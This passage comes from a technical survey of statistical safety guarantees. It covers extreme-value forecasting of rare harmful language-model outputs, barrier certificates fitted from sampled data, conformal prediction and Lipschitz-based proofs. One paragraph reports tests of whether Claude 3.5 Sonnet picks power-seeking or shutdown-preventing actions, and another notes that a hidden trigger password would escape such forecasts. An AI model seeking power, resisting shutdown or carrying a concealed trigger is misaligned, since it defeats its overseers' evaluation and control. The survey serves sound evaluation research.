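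Each of these results applies to a single prompt. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) instead varies the prompt and estimates how often models use excessive resources. It covers ten open-weight models and two frontier models, but the estimates hold only for the chosen distribution of prompts.

### Forecasting the worst query

A prompt that produces a safe-looking response may sometimes produce a harmful one. Broadwater (2026) points out in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* that a test with one response per prompt can't distinguish a model that always refuses from one that usually refuses. Broadwater therefore sends the same prompt many times and treats the responses as independent trials.

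In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test to forecast failures in the much larger set of queries a model receives in use. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a response to it shows the bad behaviour. They then use the highest elicitation probabilities in the test to predict the highest one in the larger set.

Their method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values approximately follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that it follows the Gumbel type if they convert each elicitation probability to the score

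ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. If ψₙ is the score that one query in n exceeds, then for large n

ln(1/n) = aψₙ + b.

They find a and b by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to larger n.

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries the highest elicitation probability is 10⁻³ and the tenth highest is 10⁻⁶, with the other eight on the line between them. The corresponding scores are −1.93 for one query in 1,000 and −2.63 for one in 100. The line through these points has a = −3.32 and b = −13.3, which gives the following forecasts:

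| Number of queries, n | Score, ψₙ | Elicitation probability of the worst query | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 0.000001 | Test |
| 1,000 | −1.93 | 0.001 | Test |
| 10,000 | −1.24 | 0.03 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −0.55 | 0.18 | Forecast |

No query in the test produced the behaviour more than once in 1,000 responses, but the worst of 100,000 queries is forecast to produce it in about one in six responses. The forecast is sensitive to the highest measured values. If the top query's elicitation probability were 10⁻⁴, a line through the same two positions would give 0.017 for 100,000 queries instead of 0.18. Using ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

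The total risk can be high even if no single query is very dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a 10⁻⁵ chance of eliciting a bad response, the chance of at least one is 63%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 queries about each. For most of the experiments, they calculated the probability that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku or one of their base models would give a particular harmful answer. This takes one pass through the network, whereas measuring the chance of any harmful answer requires sampling many responses.

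The researchers used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, was off by an average of 2.4. The researchers' forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If the 1.7 average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

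They also asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose between two actions, one of them bad, such as gaining power or preventing a shutdown. They varied the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) and forecast the highest probability of the bad choice. The average error was 0.05, but it was 0.14 when no system prompt in the test had made the bad choice more likely than not. These choices are easier to forecast than a particular harmful sentence because their probabilities are much higher.

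The forecasts are estimates, not upper bounds. In the experiments on dangerous substances, 34% of the forecasts were too low, whereas a 95% upper bound may be too low at most 5% of the time. The forecasts also depend on the highest scores continuing along the same line and on queries in use coming from the same distribution as the test queries.

Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for up to about a thousand times as many queries as in the test. Going from 1,000 queries to ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily messages would be a 2.5-million-fold increase. On a logarithmic scale, this would extend the line more than twice as far as their longest checked forecasts, although they argue that it needs only slightly more extrapolation. A small error in the line's slope would grow with that distance.

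The method can't detect the defect in the test system, because every start outside the defect has a failure probability of exactly zero. Each of those starts therefore has a score of minus infinity, which leaves no line to fit. The forecast would also miss a secret password that triggers a failure in a language model, even if the scores of all the other queries lay on a line.

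## Guarantees from randomly sampled states and trajectories

A barrier certificate must satisfy its conditions at every state, which nobody can check without the system's equations. But a tester who can start the system at any chosen state can record where it goes next, and then look for a function that satisfies the conditions at all the recorded states. Statistical methods can put an upper bound on how often that function violates the conditions at other states.

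### The scenario approach

Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi developed this idea in 2006 as the scenario approach. The tester writes the certificate as a weighted sum of fixed functions, such as powers of x:

B(x) = a₁φ₁(x) + a₂φ₂(x) + …

If the system moved from x to x⁺ in a recorded step, the condition that B must not rise becomes

a₁(φ₁(x⁺) − φ₁(x)) + a₂(φ₂(x⁺) − φ₂(x)) + … ≤ 0.

The terms in brackets are numbers that the tester can calculate from the recording. The condition is therefore linear in the weights, however complicated the dynamics are, and a computer can find weights that satisfy thousands of such conditions by convex optimisation. The tester needs

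N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d),

where:

- N is the number of samples, drawn independently from one distribution.
- ε is the largest fraction of unseen cases, from the same distribution, that may violate the conditions.
- β is the chance of an unlucky set of samples for which that limit doesn't hold, so the confidence is 1 − β.
- d is the number of free parameters that the computer adjusts.

Computer scientists call such a guarantee probably approximately correct (PAC), where "probably" refers to the confidence and "approximately" to the permitted exceptions. With ε = 0.001, β = 0.000001 and d = 10, the formula gives 2,000 × (13.8 + 10), or about 47,600 samples. Reducing ε to 0.000001 raises the total to about 47.6 million. Increasing the confidence by reducing β to one in a billion adds only 13,800 samples to the 47,600.

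Samari and colleagues give this formula as a simpler version of an exact condition:

Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β, with i running from 0 to d − 1.

The left side is the same as in the Clopper-Pearson equation for a test with d − 1 failures. Fitting a certificate with ten parameters therefore takes as many samples as a plain test that allows nine failures. In the example, the exact condition requires about 32,700 samples, compared with about 13,800 for a test of one fixed function with no failures allowed.

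The number of parameters matters because, in a convex problem with d parameters, at most d of the samples determine the best solution. Deleting all the others would not change it. If the tester fits a certificate to N samples and then draws one more, the new sample can violate the certificate only if it is among the d or fewer that determine the solution for all N + 1. Every sample is equally likely to be one of these, so the probability of a violation is at most d/(N + 1), or about 0.0002 in the example. This probability is an average over possible sets of N samples, whereas the formula gives a limit that holds with confidence 1 − β for the set actually drawn.

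If 47,600 starts are drawn uniformly on the defective test system, there is about a 95% chance that none lands in the defect. The computer can then accept x², which violates the condition at one state in a million, fewer than the permitted one in a thousand. With 47.6 million starts, about 48 would land in the defect, and the search would correctly fail because no function satisfies the conditions there.

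### Fitting and testing with the same samples

A function with enough parameters can satisfy the conditions at every sample and violate them almost everywhere else, so a bound that is valid for a function fixed in advance can be wrong for one chosen to fit the data. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* corrects a mistake of this kind in a 2020 paper by two of its own authors, where the argument for a theorem used the same samples at two stages. It also questions several other barrier methods that apply a bound for a fixed function to one selected from the data.

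The scenario formula doesn't cover neural networks, whose outputs are not linear in their weights. A more general bound uses the VC dimension, v, of the conditions that the certificate could impose:

N ≥ (5/ε)(ln(4/β) + v ln(40/ε)).

With v = 10 and the same ε and β as before, this requires about 606,000 samples, thirteen times as many as the scenario formula requires. A neural network usually has a VC dimension much larger than 10.

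Holding some samples back for testing often requires fewer samples overall. The tester fits the certificate to one set of samples by any method, then checks the resulting function on 13,800 fresh ones. If the function satisfies the conditions at every fresh sample, the zero-failure bound gives ε = 0.001 with the same confidence, no matter how many parameters the function has. If it fails, the tester has to draw new samples for the next attempt and divide β among the attempts.

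### From single steps to whole runs

A certificate fitted in this way limits the exceptions among single steps, but a run has many steps. If each step independently has a 0.001 chance of violating the condition, the chance of at least one exception in 1,000 steps is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

An exception isn't necessarily a failure, since B may rise a little and still be below the threshold, but the proof no longer guarantees that the run is safe. Reducing the 63% to 1% requires an ε of about 0.00001, which takes 4.7 million samples when there are ten parameters.

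This calculation assumes that every step meets exceptions at the same rate as the samples did, but exceptions can be much more frequent in real runs. Suppose the test system's defect were at zero instead of 0.9, with the same width. A uniformly drawn state would still fall in it only once in a million draws. But the state halves at each step, so every run would come within 0.000001 of zero after at most 20 steps and then fail by jumping to 2.

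The one-step paper argues that its uniform distribution serves only to measure what share of the safe set is safe to be in, and that a state's danger doesn't depend on how often the system visits it. That is correct, but the share then doesn't limit the probability that a run fails. A tester could instead sample states from real runs, but the states in a run depend on one another, so each run would supply only one independent sample.

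### One-step certificates when everything is unknown

The one-step paper considers a system whose dynamics and disturbance distribution are both unknown. In most of its experiments, the guarantee is that at least 95% of the states in the safe set have at least a 95% chance of staying in it for one more step. To establish this, the tester shows that at most 0.25% of all random steps from the set leave it. This is enough because if more than 5% of the states had more than a 5% chance of leaving, more than 0.25% of all steps would leave the set.

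At a confidence of 99.9999%, this took 15,053 recorded steps for systems with two state variables and 114,253 for one with seven. According to the paper, the number of samples depends only on the number of parameters and the chosen limits, not on the number of state variables. But each extra variable seems to have doubled the number of parameters, since the sample counts imply that the fitted polynomials had 4 coefficients for two variables, 64 for six and 128 for seven. The method would therefore soon become impractical for larger systems.

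The certificate is also unnecessary here. The method looks for a function that is zero or positive in the safe set and equal to a fixed negative number outside it. After each step, the function's value must be at least γ times its previous value, for some γ between 0 and 1. A function that is zero throughout the safe set meets these conditions if no recorded step leaves the set, and no function can meet them if any step does. The method therefore accepts a system exactly when a one-step test would record no failures, and by the zero-failure bound, that test needs only about 5,500 steps for the same guarantee. A second version, which records 45 steps from each of 3,764 starting states in two-variable systems, has the same weakness.

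The third version in the paper fits a more informative function, which gives each state its own limit on the chance of leaving the safe set. As in a barrier certificate for random disturbances, this version limits how much the function rises on average. The paper applied it to a predator-prey model in which some disturbances push the state out of the safe set, so the first two versions could certify nothing. It produced a map of safer and more dangerous states, but required 27,164 starting states with 631 steps from each, or about 17 million steps.

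### Known equations and unknown disturbances

A guarantee can extend over several steps if the certifier knows the plant's equations and lacks only the distribution of the disturbances. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) uses the equations to impose the barrier condition at every state in the safe set, but only for M sampled disturbances. The scenario formula then applies only to the disturbances.

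Call a disturbance harmless if the condition holds under it at every state. With confidence 1 − β, at least a fraction 1 − ε of disturbances are harmless. A harmless disturbance keeps the system inside the certified region, so if disturbances are independent, the chance of staying inside for k steps is at least

(1 − ε)ᵏ.

Here the multiplication is justified, because the condition covers whatever states the run visits.

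In one example, the state has two variables and must stay in a disc of radius 1. With ε = 0.01, there is 99.9% confidence that the chance of staying safe for five steps is at least 0.99⁵, or about 95.1%, from any start in the certified region. For a polynomial of degree 4 (15 coefficients), the formula requires about 4,400 sampled disturbances. The certified region covered 65% of the disc. A conventional proof against every possible disturbance needed a polynomial of degree 8 to cover 45%.

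The bound soon becomes useless over longer horizons. With ε = 0.01, it falls to 37% after 100 steps and 0.004% after 1,000. A smaller ε requires more samples, and each sample adds a condition that must hold over the whole safe set. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 raised the total computing time from 10 seconds to nearly eight minutes. Wu and colleagues found a certified region for seven of their ten example systems, compared with three for the conventional proof. For a model of a jet engine, they found none even with ε = 0.99.

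### Certificates fitted to whole trajectories

Treating each whole run as one sample avoids multiplying over steps. *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2025) trains a neural network on complete runs of T steps. The network's output must be at most zero on the initial set and positive on the unsafe set. It may rise at each step, but by less than 1/T of the gap between its highest value on the initial set and its lowest on the unsafe set. T such rises can't close the gap, so a run that satisfies these conditions is safe up to step T. At most a fraction ε of new runs violate the conditions, so the probability that a new run is unsafe is also at most ε.

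The scenario formula doesn't cover neural networks, so Rickard and colleagues look for a compression set, a small subset of the runs from which the same training procedure would produce exactly the same network. As with the samples that determine a convex solution, a smaller set means a new run is less likely to affect the training. The bound depends on the size of this set and not directly on the number of weights or state variables.

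The conditions on the initial and unsafe sets don't involve the dynamics, so the researchers check them on a dense grid of points without running the system. They don't prove that the conditions hold between grid points, though a neural network verifier could, because it needs only the certificate and the two sets.

They used 1,000 runs for each certificate and a confidence of 99.999%, and compared the result with simply counting failures in the same number of runs:

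| System | Limit on failure probability, certificate | Limit, counting failures | Computing time, certificate | Computing time, counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two variables, always safe | 4.4% | 1.1% | 2 hours | 6 seconds |
| Eight variables, always safe | 1.9% | 1.1% | 0.3 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Two variables, 1.3% of runs fail | 38.7% | 3.8% | 9 hours | 4 seconds |

The eight-variable system was quick because its initial and unsafe sets are easy to separate. In the two-variable systems, runs approach the unsafe set before turning away. When the network can't satisfy the conditions for some runs, the training procedure discards them, but they still count towards the compression set, which is why the limit was so loose for the system that sometimes fails. For safe systems, the difference between the two limits shrinks as the number of runs grows.

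The certificates from these three papers make quite different claims:

| | One-step, everything unknown | Several steps, equations known | Whole runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | A step from a random state | A disturbance | A run from a random start |
| Samples in a two-variable example | 15,053 | About 4,400 | 1,000 runs of 100 steps |
| Guarantee obtained | 95% of states have a 95% chance of staying safe for one step | 95.1% chance of staying safe for five steps, from every start in the certified region | At most 4.4% of runs fail within 100 steps |
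| Confidence | 99.9999% | 99.9% | 99.999% |
| Main assumption | States in use resemble uniform samples | The equations are right and the disturbances independent | Starts in use resemble those sampled |

For a physical system, whole runs are usually easier to collect than single steps from random states. To record such a step, the tester has to put the system in the chosen state, which may mean getting a car to the edge of a road at high speed. In Samari and colleagues' view, methods that need many independent starts are suitable mainly for simulators. However, the guarantee from whole runs ends at step T, so certifying a longer horizon requires longer runs.

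### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee for the next run without fitting a certificate. The tester starts with any program that predicts trajectories, such as a simplified model or a neural network, and follows these steps:

1. Record n new runs that played no part in building the program.
2. For each run, find the largest distance between the predicted and actual states at any step.
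3. Sort these n errors and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the radius r.

With 999 runs and α = 0.01, r is the 990th smallest prediction error. The next run then stays within r of its prediction at every step with probability at least 1 − α, or 99%. If no unsafe state lies within r of the predicted trajectory, the tester declares the run safe. At most 1% of all runs will be declared safe and then fail.

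The proof requires only that the n recorded runs and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the n + 1 runs is equally probable. The next error is then equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 errors, so the chance that it is one of the largest 1% is at most 1%. The guarantee holds even if the prediction program is poor, but r will then be large and the tester will declare few runs safe.

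Independent runs from one distribution are exchangeable. Exchangeability fails if the recorded runs took place in summer and the next one takes place in winter, if the brakes have worn since, or if the developer has updated the policy. It also fails if the policy now uses the predictions to choose its actions but did not in the recorded runs. Steps within a single run are generally not exchangeable either. In the test system, for example, the states always shrink, so their order is never random.

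Taking the largest error over the whole run keeps the risk from adding up across steps. A tester who instead calculated a separate radius for each of 1,000 steps would have to divide α by 1,000 to guarantee the same overall limit. For α = 0.01, that would take at least 99,999 runs, because the smallest α that n runs can support is 1/(n + 1).

By the same rule, a limit of one in a million takes 999,999 runs, a third of the 3 million that a plain test needs for 95% confidence. The conformal guarantee needs fewer runs because it is weaker. Samari and colleagues describe its standard form as marginal, which means that the probability is averaged over possible sets of recorded runs as well as over the next run. With 999 runs and r equal to the largest error, the chance that the next run exceeds r is at most 0.1% on average. For one particular set of recorded runs it could be higher, and the tester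 can say with 95% confidence only that it is below 0.3%, the same bound that a plain test gives after 999 runs with no failures. Other versions of conformal prediction give such a confidence level directly.

The average also covers all starting states, so it can hide the test system's defect. A program that predicts half the current state would almost certainly make no errors in 999 runs, so r would be zero and the tester would declare even a run starting at 0.9 safe.

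### What a fitted certificate adds

If a tester wants only the failure probability of random runs, counting failures is better than computing a certificate because it takes fewer samples and much less computation. A certificate is worth the extra samples and computation if the tester needs to know more about individual states. Wu and colleagues' method, for instance, covers every starting state in its region, including those that are rare in use. Rickard and colleagues suggest that certificates could also help engineers design controllers that choose actions to keep the certificate's value low.

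A certificate fitted to data can also lead to a stronger guarantee. On the same model of an electric motor, Rickard and colleagues bounded the failure probability at 1% using 1,000 runs, while an earlier method that extends the guarantee to every state used 257,149 recorded steps and known limits on how fast the system can change. If the developer later releases the equations, a checker can use them to test the fitted function at every state. A record of 47,600 passed runs could not be turned into a proof this way, because it contains no function to check.

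## Guarantees from smoothness and structure

A certificate fitted to random samples allows exceptions because nobody knows what happens between the samples. If the certifier knows how fast the next state can change as the current state changes, each sample also restricts its neighbours, and finitely many samples can cover every state. The usual limit is a Lipschitz constant L. If g(x) is the state that follows x, then for any two states x and y

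|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L·|x − y|.

### Covering every state

Suppose a tester doesn't know the test system's rule but knows that L is at most 10. The tester runs the system from 20 starts spaced 0.1 apart, from −0.95 to 0.95, and every recorded next state lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Any other state in [−1, 1] is within 0.05 of one of these starts, so its next state differs from a recorded one by at most 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 and still lies in [−1, 1]. The system is therefore safe for one step from every allowed start. Each next state is itself an allowed start, so the system is safe forever, and the claim needs no confidence level. (A tester who couldn't choose the starts would need about 170 random ones for a 95% chance of leaving no gap that is too wide.)

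If the safe range has width w and the recorded next states are at least m from its edges, the tester needs wL/(2m) points per variable, which is 2L here. With n variables, the tester needs (2L)ⁿ points in total, if the distance between two states is defined as the largest difference in any one variable.

| Lipschitz constant | Points, 1 variable | Points, 3 variables | Points, 6 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
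| 1 | 2 | 8 | 64 |
| 10 | 20 | 8,000 | 64 million |
| 550,000 | 1.1 million | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | 1.8 × 10³⁶ |

The last row is for a tester who can't exclude the defect. The defective rule jumps, so it has no Lipschitz constant. A continuous version would have to rise from 0.45 to more than 1 within a distance of 0.000001, so its constant would be at least 550,000. A tester who knows that L is at most 10 can therefore exclude the defect without making any runs.

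A tester who knows only that L is at most 550,000 needs about 1.1 million points. That is not much better than random testing, which needs 3 million runs to certify a failure probability below one in a million with 95% confidence. Random testing also needs no more runs as the number of variables grows, whereas covering all the states soon becomes impossible.

### Estimating the constant

If L is unknown, the tester can estimate it from the data. For each pair of recorded runs, the tester divides the difference between the next states by the distance between the starts, then takes the largest of these slopes as the estimate. On the defective test system, 1,000 random starts would almost certainly miss the defect, and every pair would give a slope of exactly 0.5. With L = 0.5, a single run from zero would appear to prove that the system is safe. This argument is circular because it relies on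 a constant estimated from the same samples that missed the defect.

An estimate of L can be valid if the certifier knows how fast the slope can change. Suppose the system has one variable, the slope changes by at most M per unit of distance, and neighbouring samples are h apart. The slope measured between two neighbours is the true slope at some point between them, so the true slope anywhere in the gap is at most Mh larger than the measured one. With M = 1 and h = 0.1, if the largest measured slope is 0.5, then L ≤ 0.6. But the data can't establish M either, for the same reason. For a continuous version of the defect, M would be more than 500 billion.

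Chakrabarty, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation*, prove a result for functions of several variables. They assume that the function is twice continuously differentiable and that the samples cover a region containing its steepest point. For n uniform random samples in d variables, and any small enough number s, the largest measured slope is then at least

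(1 − s)L − Cs, with probability at least 1 − 3·exp(−κns^(2d−1)).

Both C and how small s must be depend on the unknown curvature near the steepest point. The constant κ depends on the number of variables. For s = 0.1, the factor s^(2d−1) is 0.1 with one variable and 10⁻¹¹ with six, so the number of samples required can grow even faster than it does for covering.

A proof needs an upper bound on L, but the largest measured slope is at most L. Chakrabarty and colleagues therefore fit a smooth distribution to all the measured slopes and use a point in its upper tail as their estimate of L. They report that this estimate was always above L on five standard test functions of one variable, with 100 or 500 samples. For one function with L = 8.38, the estimates averaged 8.97 with 100 samples and 8.51 with 500. But their theorem covers only the measured slopes, not the estimate from the fitted distribution,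 and none of the test functions has a narrow spike.

### From most states to all of them

A scenario program by itself guarantees only that a barrier condition fails on at most a small share ε of states. A Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the condition can change between states, can also extend that guarantee to every state. This requires the condition to hold at every sample with a margin of at least L·r, where r is the radius of a ball that always contains at least a share ε of the states. The scenario bound then limits the share of states that fall short of the margin. If the condition were violated at any state, every state within r of it would fall short, which is more than the bound permits. The condition must therefore hold everywhere.

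*Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* (Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues, 2021) applies this argument to systems with random disturbances. The barrier condition limits the average rise, so the researchers run the system many times from each sampled state to estimate it. In one example, three connected rooms start at 17 to 18 °C and must stay below 29 °C for 15 minutes, or three steps. The researchers sampled 6 million states with 400 noise draws each, or 2.4 billion transitions. The certificate needed a margin of 0.39 and had one of 0.46, so the rooms stay below 29 °C with a probability of at least 80%, at 99% confidence.

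The true probability is practically 100%. In the simulated model, the rooms have no heating and cool by about 0.4 °C per step, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 °C. When the equations were known, the same kind of certificate still proved only 87.5%, so more of the shortfall comes from the barrier bound than from the missing equations.

The guarantee was meant to cover every state, but it relies on a Lipschitz constant of 1.5 that the researchers estimated from data. That value is too low for their theorem, which needs a constant that holds for all the barrier conditions. The slope of the published certificate reaches about 4.7 when all three rooms are at 30 °C, and with that constant the required margin would be 1.2. The certificate may still be valid, because the one condition that involves the dynamics changes more slowly, and a computer can check the others directly from the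 formula. Another gap in the proof is that it limits the error of the average over noise draws only at a single state, but all 6 million averages have to be accurate at once.

In a second example, a car must stay in its lane for 0.3 seconds. With 18 billion transitions, the method certified 80% safety at 90% confidence, using an estimated constant of 10. If the constant had been 10.3, the method would have produced no certificate.

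In *Data-Driven Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates* (2021), a shorter paper, Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues derived the constant instead. They considered one heated room and assumed that a difference of 1 °C now makes a difference of at most 1 °C at the next step. From this and a few other limits, they calculated a constant of 2,160. They then needed 1,018,779 states with 4,445 noise draws each to certify 90% safety over 15 minutes with 99% confidence. (The longer paper's formula, which takes account of the width of the temperature range, would require about 13 times as many states.)

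This constant doesn't depend on the samples, but it is hundreds of times higher than necessary, since the certificate's slope never exceeds about 3.1. That makes the test hundreds of times longer with one variable, and would make it hundreds of millions of times longer with three.

In *Quantifying Safety of Learning-based Self-Driving Control Using Almost-Barrier Functions*, Qin, Weng and Gao (2022) accept some exceptions to handle harder systems. They trained neural networks to steer simulated cars, then trained a second network as a barrier function. Because time is continuous in their models, they checked only the boundary between the safe and unsafe regions. Assuming that the dynamics have a Lipschitz constant around each sample, they certified 99% of the boundary for a simple car model, 86% for one with sideways slip, and 91% in the racing simulator TORCS. These figures are shares of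 the boundary's area, not probabilities of safety, since even with 99% certified, every run could in principle leave the safe region through the remaining 1%.

### Kernels and Gaussian processes

A function with a given Lipschitz constant may still have many sharp corners. Most physical behaviour is smoother, and kernel methods use this extra smoothness. A kernel measures how similar two states are. The Gaussian kernel, for example, is exp(−|x − y|²/(2ℓ²)), where ℓ is the distance over which similarity fades. These methods build functions by adding up bumps of this shape and give each function a norm, which is large if the function changes sharply over distances much shorter than ℓ.

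If the unknown function f has a norm of at most Γ and the tester records its values without noise, then at every state

|f(x) − m(x)| ≤ Γ·s(x).

Here m is the smoothest function that fits the data, as measured by its norm, and s depends only on the kernel and the positions of the samples. The value of s is zero at each sample and grows with distance from the samples. A Gaussian process gives the same m and s but treats f as random, with m(x) as the prediction and s(x) as its standard deviation. Noisy data require a wider band.

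If the norm is at most Γ, the Lipschitz constant is at most Γ/ℓ. With ℓ = 1, a continuous version of the defect would therefore need a norm of at least 550,000. Estimating Γ from the data is circular too, because m has the smallest norm of all functions that fit the data, so its norm can't be higher than the true function's and may be far lower.

Casablanca and colleagues use a Gaussian kernel in LUCID. The program uses recorded transitions to estimate the average value that a barrier function B will have after the next step, as a weighted sum of B's values at the recorded next states. It builds B from a few waves of limited frequency. Such a function can't change much between closely spaced points, so the program can check the conditions on a grid with a calculated margin. The grid check needs no assumption about the system, because the program sets how smooth B is, but the estimate of B's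 average next value does need one.

One LUCID example adds random noise to the test system's rule. Runs start between −0.5 and 0.5 and fail if they reach −0.9 or 0.9. From 1,000 transitions, LUCID certified a safety probability of 93% over 15 steps. For a car with three state variables and a neural policy, overtaking another vehicle, it certified 54% over five steps after 94 minutes of computing. For two nonlinear systems with two variables each, it certified 63% and 52% over five steps. Simulations of these examples from selected starting points gave safety probabilities of 95% to 100%.

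For the two nonlinear systems, Casablanca and colleagues certified safety only under the distribution estimated from the data. To cover the real system, a user has to supply a robustness radius, which is a bound on the estimate's error. With the first system's settings, a radius of only 0.008 would reduce the certified 63% to zero if the barrier stayed the same.

Choosing the radius requires knowing how smooth the dynamics are. The functions built from a Gaussian kernel include no polynomials, not even 0.5x, although Casablanca and colleagues write that they include all smooth functions. They can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function, including a continuous version of the defect, but only with a very large norm. From 1,000 transitions of the defective test system, LUCID would almost certainly issue the same certificate as for the sound one.

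### Equations with unknown coefficients

A certifier who knows the form of the equations and lacks only the coefficients needs far less data. Wooding and colleagues write the next state as A·D(x), where D(x) is a list of terms such as x₁, x₂ and sin x₁, and A is a table of unknown coefficients. Each step of a recorded run gives one linear equation per state variable. For these equations to have only one solution, the run needs at least as many steps as there are terms, and the steps must not repeat the same information, as they do when the system sits at an equilibrium.

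Suppose a certifier knows that the test system's rule has the form ax + bx², but doesn't know a or b. A run through 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 gives the equations 0.8a + 0.64b = 0.4 and 0.4a + 0.16b = 0.2. Their only solution is a = 0.5 and b = 0, so these two steps determine the next state from any current state.

Wooding and colleagues' three examples had two state variables and lists of four, five and six terms, and they used runs of five, six and seven samples. They then proved the reconstructed systems safe for all time with k-inductive barrier certificates. The result has no confidence level and no failure probability, but it rests entirely on the list containing every real term and on the data having no noise. (They cite work that allows for noise, or for missing terms whose size has a known limit.)

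Extra steps partly check the list, since an equation with a missing term will usually fail to reproduce them. They wouldn't expose the test system's defect, because the equation 0.5x is exactly right everywhere outside the defect. The certifier's proof would then be valid for the equation but not for the actual system.

### Monotone systems

A system is monotone if raising any state variable never lowers any variable at the next step. Two samples, at the lowest and highest corners of a box of states, then bound the next state from anywhere in the box, however many variables there are. In the sound test system, −1 leads to −0.5 and 1 leads to 0.5, so every state in between must lead to somewhere between −0.5 and 0.5. The defect breaks monotonicity, because 0.9 leads to 2 while 1 leads to 0.5.

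Heat flow often justifies the assumption. In Salamati and colleagues' model of three rooms, a warmer room never makes another room cooler, so given the same noise, the run that starts with every room at 18 °C stays at least as warm as any other allowed run. If any run reaches 29 °C, this one does too. A tester could simulate 4,600 runs from that start and, if none failed, claim with 99% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.1% from every allowed start. That would take 13,800 transitions, compared with 2.4 billion for a guarantee of 80%. But the argument would fail if a neural policy controlled the heating and, at some temperature, turned it up when the room got warmer.

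### Learning a model or certifying directly

A certifier can use data to build a model and then verify that model, as Wooding and colleagues do, or look for a certificate that fits the recorded transitions, as Salamati and colleagues do. LUCID falls between these approaches, since it learns only how to predict averages after one step.

| Example | State variables | Data | Certified result | Main assumption |
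|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wooding and colleagues, system with exponential terms | 2 | One run of 7 samples | No run ever fails | Complete list of terms, no noise |
| Casablanca and colleagues, overtaking car | 3 | 1,000 transitions | 54% safe over 5 steps | Estimate of the next step is accurate enough |
| Salamati and colleagues, one room | 1 | 4.5 billion transitions | 90% safe over 3 steps | Limits on the room's dynamics |
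| Salamati and colleagues, three rooms | 3 | 2.4 billion transitions | 80% safe over 3 steps | Lipschitz constant estimated from data |

Fitting a model first takes less data than certifying the system directly if the model's form is right, and the certifier can reuse the model for a different unsafe set or a longer horizon. But the proof applies to the model, so the certifier also needs a limit on the model's error at every state. Direct certification instead needs a limit on how much the real system can vary between samples. Samples alone cannot establish either limit. Engineers can also compare a model's terms with known physics, whereas they can learn little about how the system works from a fitted barrier function.

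### Which assumptions physics can justify

Physics can often justify a limit on the plant's behaviour. Heat flows from warm to cold, a car's mass and tyres limit its acceleration, and the equations of a pendulum have a known form. If a car can't brake harder than 10 metres per second squared, its speed can't drop by more than 1 metre per second in a tenth of a second. In the test system, a rule that the state can't move by more than 1 in a step would exclude the jump from 0.9 to 2, but not a jump to 1.5. Such limits fail in collisions and when tyres lose their grip, so the certifier has to treat those conditions separately.

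Physical laws don't limit how sharply a policy's action can change with the state. Suppose the next state changes by at most a for each unit of change in the current state and by at most b for each unit of change in the action. If the policy has Lipschitz constant L_π, then the closed loop has a constant of at most

L = a + b·L_π.

The certifier can get a and b from friction and mass, but L_π has to come from the policy itself. If the certifier has the network's weights, a simple way to bound L_π is to calculate the most each layer can stretch a difference between two inputs and multiply the results. In the test system's small ReLU policy network, the layers stretch differences by at most √2 and √0.5, so L_π is at most 1, though its true value is 0.5. The test system's plant is x + u, so a and b are both 1, L is at most 2, and four sampled states would prove the closed loop safe.

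For deep networks the product is usually far too high. Ten layers that each stretch differences by up to a factor of three give a limit of 59,049, even if the network as a whole changes gently. A verifier can often find a tighter limit, and a developer can keep the product small by restricting the weights during training, though this may reduce performance. A buyer who can only query the policy can't calculate either limit. No practical number of queries would rule out a narrow spike, so the buyer has to rely on the developer for the limit.

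## Combining test results with earlier evidence

A developer who reports 100,000 passed runs usually has other evidence, such as a proof based on an approximate model, simulation results, or years of experience with an earlier version. The zero-failure bound does not use this evidence, but Bayesian inference can include it in the prior, which gives each possible failure probability a weight for how plausible the assessor finds it before the test. After N passed runs, the assessor multiplies the weight of each failure probability q by (1 − q)ᴺ and rescales the weights to add up to 1. The total weight on values up to a limit p is then the probability that the system meets that limit. Engineers also call this probability a confidence.

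### How a convenient prior can decide the result

Suppose an assessor has reviewed a system's design and is 90% confident that it fails less than once in a million runs. The assessor now wants to show by testing that it fails less than once in 100,000 runs. The calculation needs a prior that covers every possible failure probability, so the assessor spreads the other 10% evenly between one in a million and 1.

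After only 1,000 passed runs, this prior gives 99.99% confidence in the claim. Testing alone would need about 300,000 passed runs to give 95%. The even spread is less neutral than it looks, because it puts 99% of the doubtful share on systems that fail in more than 1% of runs, which a short test rules out. It leaves hardly any weight on systems that fail once in 10,000 runs, which would usually pass.

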